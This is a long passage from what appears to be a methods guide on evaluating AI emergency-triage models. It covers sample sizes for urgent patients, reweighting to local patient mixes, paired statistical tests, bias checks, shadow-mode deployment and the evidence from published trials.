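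Evidence from one method and one disease is limited, but later tests gave similar results. Andersen and colleagues used eight types of model to retrain published models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing changed AUROC by −0.002 to −0.01 and made the Brier score worse by 0.029 to 0.080. In the one case where AUROC rose clearly, from 0.88 to 0.91 after undersampling, the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

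Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, explain why so many papers report success with SMOTE. In their benchmark, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on the geometric mean of the recalls, which rewards catching more of the rare group, but in only 49.7% on AUROC and 34.3% on AUPRC. With strong models, training on the original data and tuning the decision threshold beat SMOTE even on the geometric mean. None of the 71 empirical studies they audited measured calibration.

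### Replies in favour of rebalancing

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) accepts that rebalancing harms calibration but argues that the damage from SMOTE is small and easy to repair. Liu tested two kinds of tree-based model on five public datasets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
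|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Undersampling was the riskiest method, especially on a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, where it left only about 50 cases for training. Class weights shifted the probabilities much less than the odds calculation predicts, so a tester should check a weighted model's calibration before correcting for the weights. Liu also found that the simple odds correction fails for SMOTE, because the synthetic cases change the features of the rare class as well as its frequency.

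The table is weak evidence for SMOTE, though. SMOTE's gain in AUROC disappeared after recalibration, partly because recalibration used some of the training data. Liu also recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the better calibration may not be due to SMOTE at all. Van den Goorbergh's group had already argued that rebalancing followed by recalibration is worthwhile only if it makes the model better at separating patients.

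There are stronger arguments for rebalancing. It helps weak models: in a large benchmark by Kovács that Intharah and colleagues review, SMOTE raised the average AUROC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. Most of the evidence against rebalancing also concerns yes-or-no outcomes, and a 2026 benchmark by R. Liu and Luo found resampling more competitive when there are several classes, as there are in triage. Nobody seems to have run the decisive test, which would compare rebalancing with a harm-based threshold on a five-level scale. And where software returns only a level, there is no threshold to move, so changing the training may be the only way to make it more cautious.

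For a classifier that gives probabilities, the better default is still to train on the original data, check calibration and set the threshold according to how serious each type of error is. If a developer has used SMOTE, the tester should ask whether it was applied before or after the test patients were set aside. If it was applied before, some synthetic training patients may be built partly from test patients, so the model is trained on information from the test set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications make this mistake. They cite a review of more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect scores for predicting premature birth. Those scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

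## Building a test set with enough urgent patients

Splitting the data before training keeps the test fair, but the test set can still contain too few urgent patients to measure under-triage. This happened in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*. The researchers needed audio recordings of nurses talking with patients, and fewer than ten nurses at the hospital in Lille volunteered to make them. Of 73,236 visits in seven months, 657 (0.9%) had a usable recording and complete data, and only four of those patients were in the most urgent class. The included patients were also slightly less urgent on average than the rest. The researchers think nurses may have found it easier to record when triage was less chaotic.

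The best model separated those four patients from everyone else perfectly (AUROC 1.0), but the researchers warn against relying on this result. The study also reports that the model recognized 87.8% of the 90 patients in the top two classes, but these were all such patients in the dataset, and the model had trained on 71 of them. Its accuracy was 100% on its training patients and about 50% on the others. If it placed all 71 correctly, it recognized only 8 of the 19 it had not seen. Mixing the two groups would also explain the overall accuracy of 90.0%, which is the average across 526 training patients at 100% and 131 others at 50%.

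### How many level 1 patients a test needs

If a model's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n urgent patients is (1 − m)ⁿ. When a model misses none, a tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any miss rate that makes this chance less than 5%. With four patients, that rules out only miss rates above 53%. A model that misses half of all urgent patients would catch all four in about one test out of 16.

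To show with 95% confidence that a model's miss rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 urgent patients and no misses, because a model that misses 5% of urgent patients would have a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, just under 5%, of catching all 59. In general, zero misses in n urgent patients rules out miss rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

At the Korean children's hospital, 1.7% of visits are level 1, so collecting 59 level 1 patients would take about 3,500 consecutive visits on average. A 95% chance of getting at least 59 would require about 4,300 visits. In American emergency departments, where 0.2% of visits by children under 15 are level 1, collecting 59 would take almost 30,000 of those visits on average.

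Many good models would also fail a test that allows no misses. A model that misses 1% of level 1 patients has only a 55% chance of triaging 59 of them without a miss. Allowing a few misses lets more good models pass, but the test then needs more patients to give the same 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

| Misses allowed | Level 1 patients needed | Consecutive visits, Korean mix | Chance that a model with a 1% miss rate passes |
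|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 3,500 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 5,500 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 7,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 9,000 | 93% |
| 5 | 208 | 12,300 | 98% |

The tester has to choose the row before seeing any results. Someone who starts with 59 patients and extends the test to 93 after one miss gives a poor model two chances to pass.

The tester also has to define a miss in advance. By the same arithmetic, a model can miss up to six of the 251 level 1 children in the test by Lee and colleagues and still pass. Each model sent four of these children to level 4 or 5, so both pass if only severe under-triage counts as a miss. If any less urgent level counts, XGBoost missed 120 children and the language model 155, and both fail badly.

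### Three ways to draw the sample

The table compares three designs, each aiming for 59 level 1 patients on a five-level scale.

| Design | Records to label | Accuracy and precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive visits | About 3,500 | Correct as they stand | Most of the labelling effort goes on common levels |
| Extra patients from the urgent levels | 59 at level 1 plus a random sample of the rest | Correct after reweighting | The weights are easy to get wrong |
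| Equal numbers at every level | 295 | Need reweighting and stay imprecise | Too few ordinary patients to measure false alarms |

If the nurse's recorded level is the reference label, no extra labelling is needed, and there is little reason to use anything but consecutive visits. If an expert panel assigns the labels, sampling extra urgent patients is probably the best choice, because few hospitals can ask three clinicians to read 3,500 records.

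However, the hospital doesn't know what level the panel will assign a patient until the panel has read the record, so it has to sample by the level the nurse assigned. In the invented example below, a department with 10,000 visits has its panel review half of the patients whom nurses put in level 1 or 2, and one in 30 of the rest.

| | Nurse gave level 1 or 2 | Nurse gave level 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
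| All visits | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Records reviewed | 500 | 300 |
| Visits each record stands for | 2 | 30 |
| High-acuity according to the panel | 400 | 9 |
| Of these, recognized by the model | 360 | 3 |

Without weighting, recall is 363 out of 409, or 89%. But each of the 400 patients the nurses recognized stands for two visits, while each of the nine they missed stands for 30. The department therefore had 400 × 2 + 9 × 30 = 1,070 high-acuity patients, and the model would have recognized 360 × 2 + 3 × 30 = 810 of them, or 76%. The unweighted figure is too high because the sample underrepresents the patients whom both the nurses and the model tend to miss.

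The weighted figure also depends heavily on a few patients. If the model had recognized five of the nine instead of three, recall would be 81%. A hospital that suspects its nurses miss many level 2 patients should therefore review more level 3 records, where most of those patients will be.

### Converting results to the hospital's own mix

Akan, Kucuk and colleagues (2026) used a balanced test in *Artificial intelligence-driven triage in emergency departments*. Türkiye sorts patients into red, yellow and green, with red the most urgent. The researchers took 170 adults of each colour from one hospital. Their most accurate model, a logistic regression, placed 90.2% of the 510 patients correctly, including 162 of the 170 green patients. In a real department, far fewer than a third of patients are red.

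Akan and colleagues do not report the real patient mix at their Turkish hospital, but the Malaysian hospital in *Multimodal Attention-based Deep Learning for Emergency Triage with Electronic Health Records* uses the same three colours, and its patients were 5% red, 39% yellow and 56% green. The Turkish results for red and yellow appear only in a figure, so the counts in those two rows below are invented to fit the published totals. The last three columns apply the same rates to 10,000 arrivals with the Malaysian mix.

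| Reference label | Test: red | yellow | green | Per 10,000: red | yellow | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 151 | 17 | 2 | 444 | 50 | 6 |
| Yellow | 14 | 147 | 9 | 321 | 3,372 | 207 |
| Green | 1 | 7 | 162 | 33 | 231 | 5,336 |

To convert a row, the tester divides each count by the row total and multiplies by the number of such patients the hospital expects. For example, if 14 of 170 yellow patients were assigned to red and the hospital expects 3,900 yellow patients, the converted count is 14 / 170 × 3,900, or about 321.

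| | Balanced test | Malaysian mix |
|---|---|---|
| Red recall | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Red precision | 91.0% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy | 90.2% | 91.5% |

Recall stays the same because it is calculated within one row. Precision falls because yellow patients now outnumber red ones by almost eight to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them as red produces many false alerts. Nurses who expected nine in ten red alerts to be real would find that almost half were false. Accuracy hardly changes because the model does best on green patients, who are now the majority.

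Accuracy can also change a lot with the mix of patients. Heerschap and colleagues tested their tools only on patients whom the hospital later admitted, and the prompted tool's accuracy was 57.5%. With the mix of triage levels that Raita and colleagues found in American emergency departments, the same per-level recalls would give about 28%, because the tool classified none of the 43 level 4 and 5 patients correctly and these levels make up 37% of ordinary arrivals. The same reweighting lowers its overall under-triage rate to 2.7%, so the change in patient mix alone would make the tool look much less accurate and much safer.

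Reweighting doesn't remove the uncertainty of a small sample. In the Turkish example, one of the 170 green patients was classified as red, and that patient represents 33 patients in the real mix. The true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2%, which would put 181 green patients in the red zone and reduce red precision to 47%. A test of false alarms needs many more patients from the common levels than a balanced set has.

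Reweighting also assumes that patients within a level resemble those the hospital will see. A level 3 patient who is later admitted is probably sicker than a typical level 3 patient, so the 28% above is only a rough estimate. Written cases are also unrepresentative if their writers choose clear examples. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini pairs of children's notes and asked which child was more urgent. The model was right 73% of the time, and more often when the two children's levels were further apart. A test built from obvious emergencies and obvious colds would have overstated its ability.

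The mix of urgency levels also sets the baseline accuracy for a test of written cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six language models had an overall accuracy of 89.11%, but 25 of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 50%.

### Confidence intervals for small counts

A miss rate without an interval means little when there are few misses, and some common ways of calculating intervals are unreliable with such small numbers. Lee and colleagues used a bootstrap, drawing 500 random samples of patients from the test set, with replacement, for each model and recording how much the rate varied between samples. Each model had four severe misses among 251 level 1 children, so the published intervals (0.17% to 3.22% for XGBoost and 0.36% to 3.25% for the language model) differ only because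 of the random draws.

The exact binomial interval, which comes from a formula instead of random draws, is 0.4% to 4.0% for both models. The bootstrap therefore slightly understates how high the true rate could be. With zero misses it fails, because every redrawn sample also has zero misses and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For fewer than about ten misses, the exact interval or the similar Wilson interval is better.

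### Comparing two models on the same patients

When two models are tested on the same patients, the difference between their results depends only on the patients whom one model got right and the other got wrong. McNemar's test uses just those patients. If the models were equally good, each of these patients would be equally likely to count against either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

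The Malaysian paper claims that its new model makes fewer of the most dangerous errors, in which red patients are sent to green. The new model made 66 such errors and the older model made 74. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of these errors the two models shared, which the paper does not report. The table shows three possible overlaps that fit the published totals.

| Red patients both models sent to green | Only the older model did | Only the new model did | p-value |
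|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 24 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 74 | 66 | 0.55 |

The top row would be fairly strong evidence, but it requires the new model to have made no error that the older model avoided. That is unlikely for two models trained separately, so the difference of eight is most likely noise.

The totals also count some patients more than once. The researchers split the same 11,102 visits at random ten times, trained both models each time and added up the errors. That gave 13,876 test results, more than there were visits, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values in the table suggest. Their own significance tests compared accuracy, F1 and AUROC across the ten splits and gave p-values of 0.005 or less. These are probably too small, because the ten training sets shared most of their patients and the results therefore aren't independent. None of their tests covered under-triage.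 The new model sent 1,157 yellow patients to green, compared with 1,375 for the other model, and this difference is much harder to explain by chance.

The Korean comparison of severe under-triage has stronger statistical support. XGBoost made 143 of these errors and the language model 97. Even in the least favourable case, where the two models had no errors in common, the p-value would be about 0.004. Heerschap and colleagues did publish McNemar tests, and they reported that their prompted tool's under-triage rate was 16.7 percentage points lower than the other tool's (95% interval 15.8 to 17.6).

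Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a common substitute for a paired test, but it ignores the pairing and can miss a real difference. Akan and colleagues used it to warn against ranking their best models. They were right to be cautious, because the top two differed by only two patients out of 510, but a paired test would have been a better basis for the warning.

### Subgroups by complaint, age, sex and language

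The overall rate can hide weak results for one kind of illness as well as for one triage level. The prompted tool in SAFE-Triage under-triaged 13.1% of all patients but 26.3% of the 551 with acute neurological complaints such as seizures, slurred speech or weakness on one side. The other tool under-triaged 58.3% of these neurological patients. The prompted tool under-triaged 14.2% of the 627 patients with injuries, close to its overall rate.

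Part of the neurological gap comes from the mix of triage levels. The tool almost never under-triaged level 3 patients, who made up a smaller share of the neurological group, where 84.6% of patients were high-acuity, compared with 60.4% overall. Among high-acuity patients only, the under-triage rate was about 31% for neurological complaints and 22% overall. This smaller gap could also be due to the mix, since the tool under-triaged 67.1% of level 1 patients and 10.4% of level 2 patients. The gap would disappear if level 1 patients made up about 37% of the high-acuity neurological group, compared with 20% overall, but the paper doesn't give that breakdown.

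Whatever the explanation, a patient with a possible stroke has a one in four chance of being under-triaged. The explanation does affect the remedy, because extra training on neurological cases may not help much if the tool is weak at level 1 in general.

In the Korean test, the language model severely under-triaged 23 of 2,019 infants (1.14%) and 19 of 2,221 adolescents (0.86%), compared with about 0.5% of children in the two age groups between. Yet its quadratic weighted kappa was highest in infants, so comparing age groups by kappa would have suggested that the model worked best for them. The under-triage rates are calculated from all children in each age group, and the paper doesn't report how many infants were high-acuity, so the difference could again reflect the mix of patients. Lee and colleagues treat their subgroup results as exploratory. They analyzed age and symptoms, but not sex.

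Small samples are a bigger problem for subgroups than for the whole test set. Dividing the 251 level 1 children into four age groups and two sexes would leave about 31 in each cell. Even if the model missed none of the children in a cell, the tester couldn't rule out a miss rate of 9% for that group. A tester who checks 20 subgroups should also expect about one to differ "significantly" by chance. It helps to choose a few groups in advance, such as infants, patients with neurological complaints and patients who need an interpreter, and sample extra urgent patients from each.

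Language needs attention when the model reads free text. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on Korean notes may not work in another language or with other ways of writing notes. Heerschap and colleagues did not test people with limited literacy or a language barrier, and their simulated patient was cooperative and articulate. A patient who speaks through an interpreter may have a shorter note, and only a test that includes such patients can show whether the model treats a short note as a sign of mild illness.

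### Changing one detail in the record

Another way to test for bias is to give the model the same patient twice with one detail changed. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so the tester doesn't need hundreds of urgent patients from every group.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which Philip Jarrett and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Using emergency department records from two American hospitals, they paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival and asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse. The models did much better than chance with neutral records. The researchers then added details, including psychiatric history, drug use and frequent visits, to see whether the models' choices changed.

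Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that researchers ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. When the record described the patient who would deteriorate as a frequent visitor, a model switched to the other patient up to 9.4% of the time. When it described a history of psychiatric emergencies, a model switched up to 9.5% of the time. These are the worst results for any model and dataset, and the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

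Any added text might change some answers, so comparing wordings is more informative. "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and "17 visits in the past 12 months" describe similar people, but stigmatizing wordings like the second did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. A hospital can repeat this test with phrases its own nurses use and, if the effect is large, remove such phrases before the note reaches the model.

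In Jarrett and colleagues' test, adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. However, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) cites work by Omar and colleagues in which language models over-triaged marginalized groups with the same clinical details as other patients. Both results can be true, because Jarrett and colleagues counted a change as harmful when it moved priority away from the patient who later deteriorated, and over-triage of a whole group would not necessarily do that. Their test also compared two patients at a time, so it doesn't show how far a stigmatizing detail would move someone in a full waiting room.

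### Later patients and other hospitals

Lee and colleagues divided their visits at random, so the model trained on patients from the same years, pandemic waves and flu seasons as those in its test. A hospital will use the model on patients from later years, and the researchers acknowledge that the random split may make the results look better than they would be on those patients. A stricter design trains on the earlier years and tests on the last one. The Malaysian study excluded the pandemic years, so its records run from 2017 to 2019, and even the newest were more than six years old when the paper appeared in July 2026.

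Little is known about how much a model's performance drops in a new hospital. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* lists the lack of external validation, meaning tests on patients from other hospitals, among the main weaknesses of the prediction models it reviewed. Akan and colleagues did no external validation either. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the patients into ten groups and testing on each group after training on the other nine. This avoids testing a model on the patients it was trained on, but all of the patients still come from one hospital.

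The type of model may affect how well it performs after the change. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026; not the Korean team) found that language models held up better than conventional machine learning when the patient mix shifted or data were missing. It also tested for bias across combinations of sex and race, where, as the title suggests, the results were less reassuring.

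A hospital can test a model on its own visits from a later period fairly quickly if it uses the nurses' levels as the reference. The Korean department had about 1,160 eligible visits a month, so three months would include roughly 59 level 1 children. Smaller departments will need longer, or could pool urgent patients with neighbouring hospitals that use the same scale and similar notes.

The tester should then compare recall at each level with the developer's figures. If recall is similar at every level and only accuracy or precision has changed, the patient mix is the likely cause, and reweighting will show what accuracy and precision to expect. If recall at level 1 or 2 has fallen, reweighting can't help, because the model is missing a larger share of these patients than it did in the developer's test. The hospital should read the records of the missed patients to find out whether the cause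 is the notes, missing vital signs or a different way of assigning levels.

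## Comparing the model with current triage and deciding whether to deploy

Suppose a hospital tests a model on its own later patients and finds that it misses 15% of the high-acuity ones. That is an improvement if the triage nurses miss 30%, but much worse than current triage if they miss 3%.

### Scoring the nurses on the same patients

Published comparisons of nurses and models have conflicting results. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used a physician's triage levels as the reference for 1,505 children. Nurses placed 81 of the 129 level 2 children in level 3 or 4. They were wrong by two or more levels for 27 children, compared with 11 for ChatGPT 4o and 75 for Grok 3. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* also used doctors' levels as the reference, for 500 patients on a three-colour scale. Nurses under-triaged 3.4%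 of red patients, while the most accurate AI model under-triaged 42.6%.

A hospital therefore can't use published miss rates for nurses as its comparator. Those rates also vary several-fold with the reference label, as in the Californian and Korean figures. A fair comparison must score the hospital's own nurses and the model on the same patients against the same label. That label can't be the nurse's recorded triage level, because the nurses would then have a miss rate of zero.

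The obvious alternative is an expert panel whose members don't know which level came from the nurse and which from the model. Even then, a panel that works from the written record will be biased against the nurse, because it has roughly the same information as the model, while the nurse also saw the patient. If a nurse gave a patient a more urgent level because he looked grey and sweaty, but didn't write that down, the decision will be scored as over-triage. Checking the disagreements against the patients' later outcomes catches some of these cases.

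### An acceptance rule fixed in advance

Before seeing any results, the hospital should decide what result would justify using the model. The hypothetical rule below allows the model to place a level 1 patient in level 2 because it is for a department where level 2 patients see a clinician within minutes.

| Reference label | Error | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Model chooses level 3, 4 or 5 | 5% |
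| Level 2 | Model chooses level 3, 4 or 5 | 25%, and at most 5 percentage points worse than the nurses |
| Levels 3 to 5 | Model chooses level 1 or 2 | 8%, set by capacity |

Each limit is met only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below it, which is why the test needs so many urgent patients.

The ceilings apply to each urgent level separately because a tool can meet a single ceiling for all patients while under-triaging most of those at level 1. Both tools that Heerschap and colleagues tested would have met a 30% ceiling on overall under-triage, although they under-triaged 67.1% and 85.1% of level 1 patients.

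The comparison with the nurses is a non-inferiority test. It asks whether the data rule out the model being worse than current triage by more than a stated margin. Suppose the panel finds 300 level 2 patients. The nurses missed 90 (30%) and the model 96 (32%). Both missed the same 66, so the model alone missed 30 and the nurses alone missed 24. With b and c for those two counts and n for all 300 patients,

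difference = (b − c) / n = 6 / 300 = 2 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 2.4 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 3 points better than the nurses to 7 points worse. An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference, and a vendor might present that as "as good as nurses". The model fails the non-inferiority test because the interval extends past the 5-point margin. With four times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would extend only to 4.4 points worse, and the model would pass.

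The model would still probably miss more patients than the nurses do. In a department with 25 level 2 patients a day, a 5-point margin permits up to about nine more misses a week, and someone has to say what the hospital gains in return, such as a shorter queue or more nursing time at the bedside. Without such a gain, the margin should be zero.

Non-inferiority is also an easy standard to meet where current triage is poor, as it was with the nurses who missed 81 of 129 level 2 children. This is why an absolute ceiling is needed as well. The model above has a 32% miss rate, which fails the 25% ceiling however many patients the hospital tests.

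### What 200 visits a day can absorb

The developer of that model might respond by lowering its decision threshold. Suppose it now misses only 15% of high-acuity patients but places 12% of the other patients in level 1 or 2, compared with 5% for the nurses. In a department with 200 visits a day and the American mix of triage levels, about 29 patients are high-acuity and 171 are not.

| Patients per day | Nurses | Model |
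|---|---|---|
| High-acuity patients recognized | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| Other patients placed in level 1 or 2 | 8.6 | 20.5 |
| Total placed in level 1 or 2 | 28.9 | 45.2 |

The model finds about four more high-acuity patients a day and sends 12 more false alarms with them, so the urgent area receives 16 extra patients. Whether it can take them depends on how long they stay. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, give a median stay of 311 minutes for three American departments. At that length,

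extra beds occupied = 16.3 patients × 5.2 hours / 24 hours = 3.5

That is an average over the whole day, and the need will be greater in the afternoon and evening. If the department has no spare beds, the model's new false alarms will delay the high-acuity patients it was meant to help.

Reversing the same calculation gives the limit on over-triage. A department that can spare two beds in its urgent area can take about nine more patients a day. Four of them are the newly recognized high-acuity patients, which leaves room for about five more false alarms, or 13.5 in total. Divided by 171, that is 8%. The model exceeds this limit at its present threshold, so the developer has to find a threshold between the two, if one meets all the limits.

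Some models would add fewer false alarms than this. The increase that Ashour and El-Banna project would be only about one to two and a half a day here.

### From old records to live patients

A retrospective test on records of past visits comes first because it is cheap and harms nobody. It measures how often the model is wrong at each triage level. But those records are tidier than the information available at the triage desk. Someone may have filled in a missing temperature or corrected the chief complaint before a researcher extracted the record.

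In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model assesses live patients as they arrive and stores its answer without showing it to anyone. The hospital learns how often a vital sign is missing when the nurse decides, whether the model answers in time, and how often it gives no answer. The hospital can also compare the model fairly with the nurses, since neither can influence the other.

A large study at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York compared a model's predictions with those of triage nurses. According to Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the nurses and a model trained on 1.8 million past visits both predicted whether patients would be admitted, for 46,912 new visits in September and October 2024. The nurses identified 64.8% of admitted patients and the model 70.8%. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions,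 Driving More Timely, Effective Care* reports that more than 500 nurses took part. Admission is a different target from urgency, but a hospital could collect acuity levels in the same way.

Before silent running begins, the hospital should decide who will act when the model gives level 1 to someone the nurse has sent to the waiting room. This will happen sooner or later, and it is an ethical problem if staff look at the stored answers only at the end of the month, because nobody will act on them in time. A senior nurse outside the triage room could see these large disagreements at once and check the patient, though this would make the test slightly less silent.

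Only supervised use, in which nurses see the model's advice and make the final decision, can show how they use that advice. Many errors at this stage won't have appeared before, so the hospital should start with a few trained nurses or one shift. It should also decide in advance who can switch the model off and which results would lead them to do so.

Monitoring also gets harder once nurses see the model's advice, because the levels they record then partly reflect it. Rising agreement between nurses and the model may mean only that nurses have stopped questioning it. A panel should therefore keep reviewing a random sample of records without seeing the nurse's or the model's level. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that, across more than 100,000 scans at one hospital system, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the blood clots in the lung that an AI tool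 flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or become less careful, and the rejection rate alone can't show which.

### Three departments before and after

The largest study of a triage model in routine use is by Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, in *NEJM AI* (2025). It covers three emergency departments in one American health system, which introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before the tool's introduction with the 180 days after at each site, 174,648 visits in all. Levin and colleagues describe the design and main results in their economic analysis of the same data.

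The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival to predict critical care (admission to intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of hospital admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with an explanation in plain language, and can choose a different level.

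| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

(The counts for levels 1 and 2 are the total minus the other levels.) The main change was that nurses moved many patients from level 3 to levels 4 and 5, where a fast-track area can treat them without a bed. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

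Visits rose by 9%, but the number of patients assigned to levels 1 and 2 did not. Had their share stayed the same, there would have been about 2,200 more. Nurses may have been over-triaging these patients until the tool corrected them, or some may have been high-acuity patients who now waited longer. Counts of assigned levels are consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing between them requires data on which patients needed critical care and the levels they were assigned before and after the tool was introduced, preferably with a panel's labels as well.

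The study had no comparison group of departments working without the tool over the same period, which included much of the pandemic, when the mix of patients changed. The staggered start helps a little, because a change that affected all three sites in the same month would come at a different time relative to each site's start date. Levin and colleagues accept that some of the change may have had other causes. They also leave out the 2.2% of visits in which the patient left before staff decided where they should go next, a group that includes people who gave up waiting.

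Some of the researchers work for the diagnostics company Danaher. Revenue rose by $15.4 million over the 180 days. Levin and colleagues estimate that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. A hospital that sees the $12.6 million figure will find it hard to switch the tool off, which is one more reason to write down the safety limits before deployment.

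### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can separate a model's effect from other changes made at the same time. The most careful one in a setting close to triage is MADLAD, which Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) ran at two Swedish ambulance centres and reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. A server randomly assigned 1,245 situations in which two or more patients were waiting and one ambulance came free. In one group, the dispatcher saw which patient the model rated as highest risk. In the other, the model's scores were calculated but hidden, so the control group was also a silent run.

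Each patient then received a National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of how abnormal someone's vital signs are, based on the first readings the ambulance crew took. The crews didn't know which group a patient was in, and the model wasn't trained on this score. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score or one tied for it.

| How the decision was made | Correct |
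|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the model's advice | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| By always following the advice (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

The gain of about six points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues say that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can make it significant or not. They stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Of the 350 discarded assignments, 200 had started in the control group, so some dispatchers may have pressed the button again when they got no advice. Even so, the trial is better evidence than any retrospective accuracy figure, because it measured decisions that people made about real patients.

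The trial's monitoring committee also tracked how well the model's scores matched the patients' later vital signs. Early on, the committee thought the match was getting worse, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data. Over nearly four years they found no steady decline.

A much larger study has more dramatic results but deserves less trust. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) divided 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital equally among a commercial AI tool called Infermedica, the ESI and the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI tool than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, 95% interval 0.32 to 0.47). However, Boğa describes the study as randomized in some places and observational in others, and warns against concluding that the tool caused the difference.

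An interval that narrow requires roughly 370 deaths among the 6,000 Manchester patients, or about 6%, which is odd because the study had excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate threat to life. In *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*, at least 99% of patients in every category except the most urgent were alive after 12 hours. Better triage of stable patients is unlikely to prevent deaths on that scale, and a hospital shouldn't rely on the result until someone has replicated it.

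Most prospective studies leave out the sickest patients. MADLAD included only low-priority calls. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 138 patients in Riyadh and excluded anyone who needed immediate resuscitation. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* excluded levels 1 and 2 on the Korean scale for ethical and practical reasons. Those are good reasons, but the exclusions leave the least prospective evidence for the patients whom under-triage harms most. The three American departments are the main exception.

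### Nurse and model together

A nurse who uses a model doesn't have the same miss rate as the model alone. The 200-visit department illustrates how large the difference can be. The nurses alone miss 30% of high-acuity patients, and the model alone misses 15%. The table assumes that the nurses' errors and the model's errors are independent.

| What the nurse does with the advice | High-acuity patients missed | False alarms among other patients | Patients in levels 1 and 2 per day |
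|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30% | 5% | 29 |
| Always follows it | 15% | 12% | 45 |
| Treats the patient as urgent if either thinks so | 4.5% | 16.4% | 56 |
| Treats the patient as urgent only if both think so | 40.5% | 0.6% | 18 |

One model and one group of nurses can thus miss anywhere from 4.5% to 40.5%, depending on how they work together. In practice the range is narrower, because both miss some patients who look well. If the nurses also missed every patient the model missed, the third row would rise to 15% and the last would fall to 30%. At Mount Sinai, combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model's results, which suggests that the nurses' predictions rarely added useful information.

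The first row is realistic. In the Dutch MARS-ED trial, doctors assessed 1,303 emergency patients, made a provisional plan, and then, for half of the patients, saw a score that predicted death within 31 days. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' intuition. Seeing the score changed the treatment plan for only one patient out of 644, even though it was higher than the doctor had expected in 26.6% of cases and lower in 24.6%. The score used laboratory results and arrived after the doctor had made a provisional plan, so triage advice that appears before the nurse decides may have more influence.

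MADLAD falls between the first two rows. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient chosen by the model in 80.9% of situations when they could see its advice, and in 54.0% when they couldn't. If those who saw the advice had always followed it, their accuracy would have been about four percentage points higher, or some 26 more correct decisions out of 660. The interface also showed how confident the model was. The model's choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of the others, but dispatchers followed it equally often in both.

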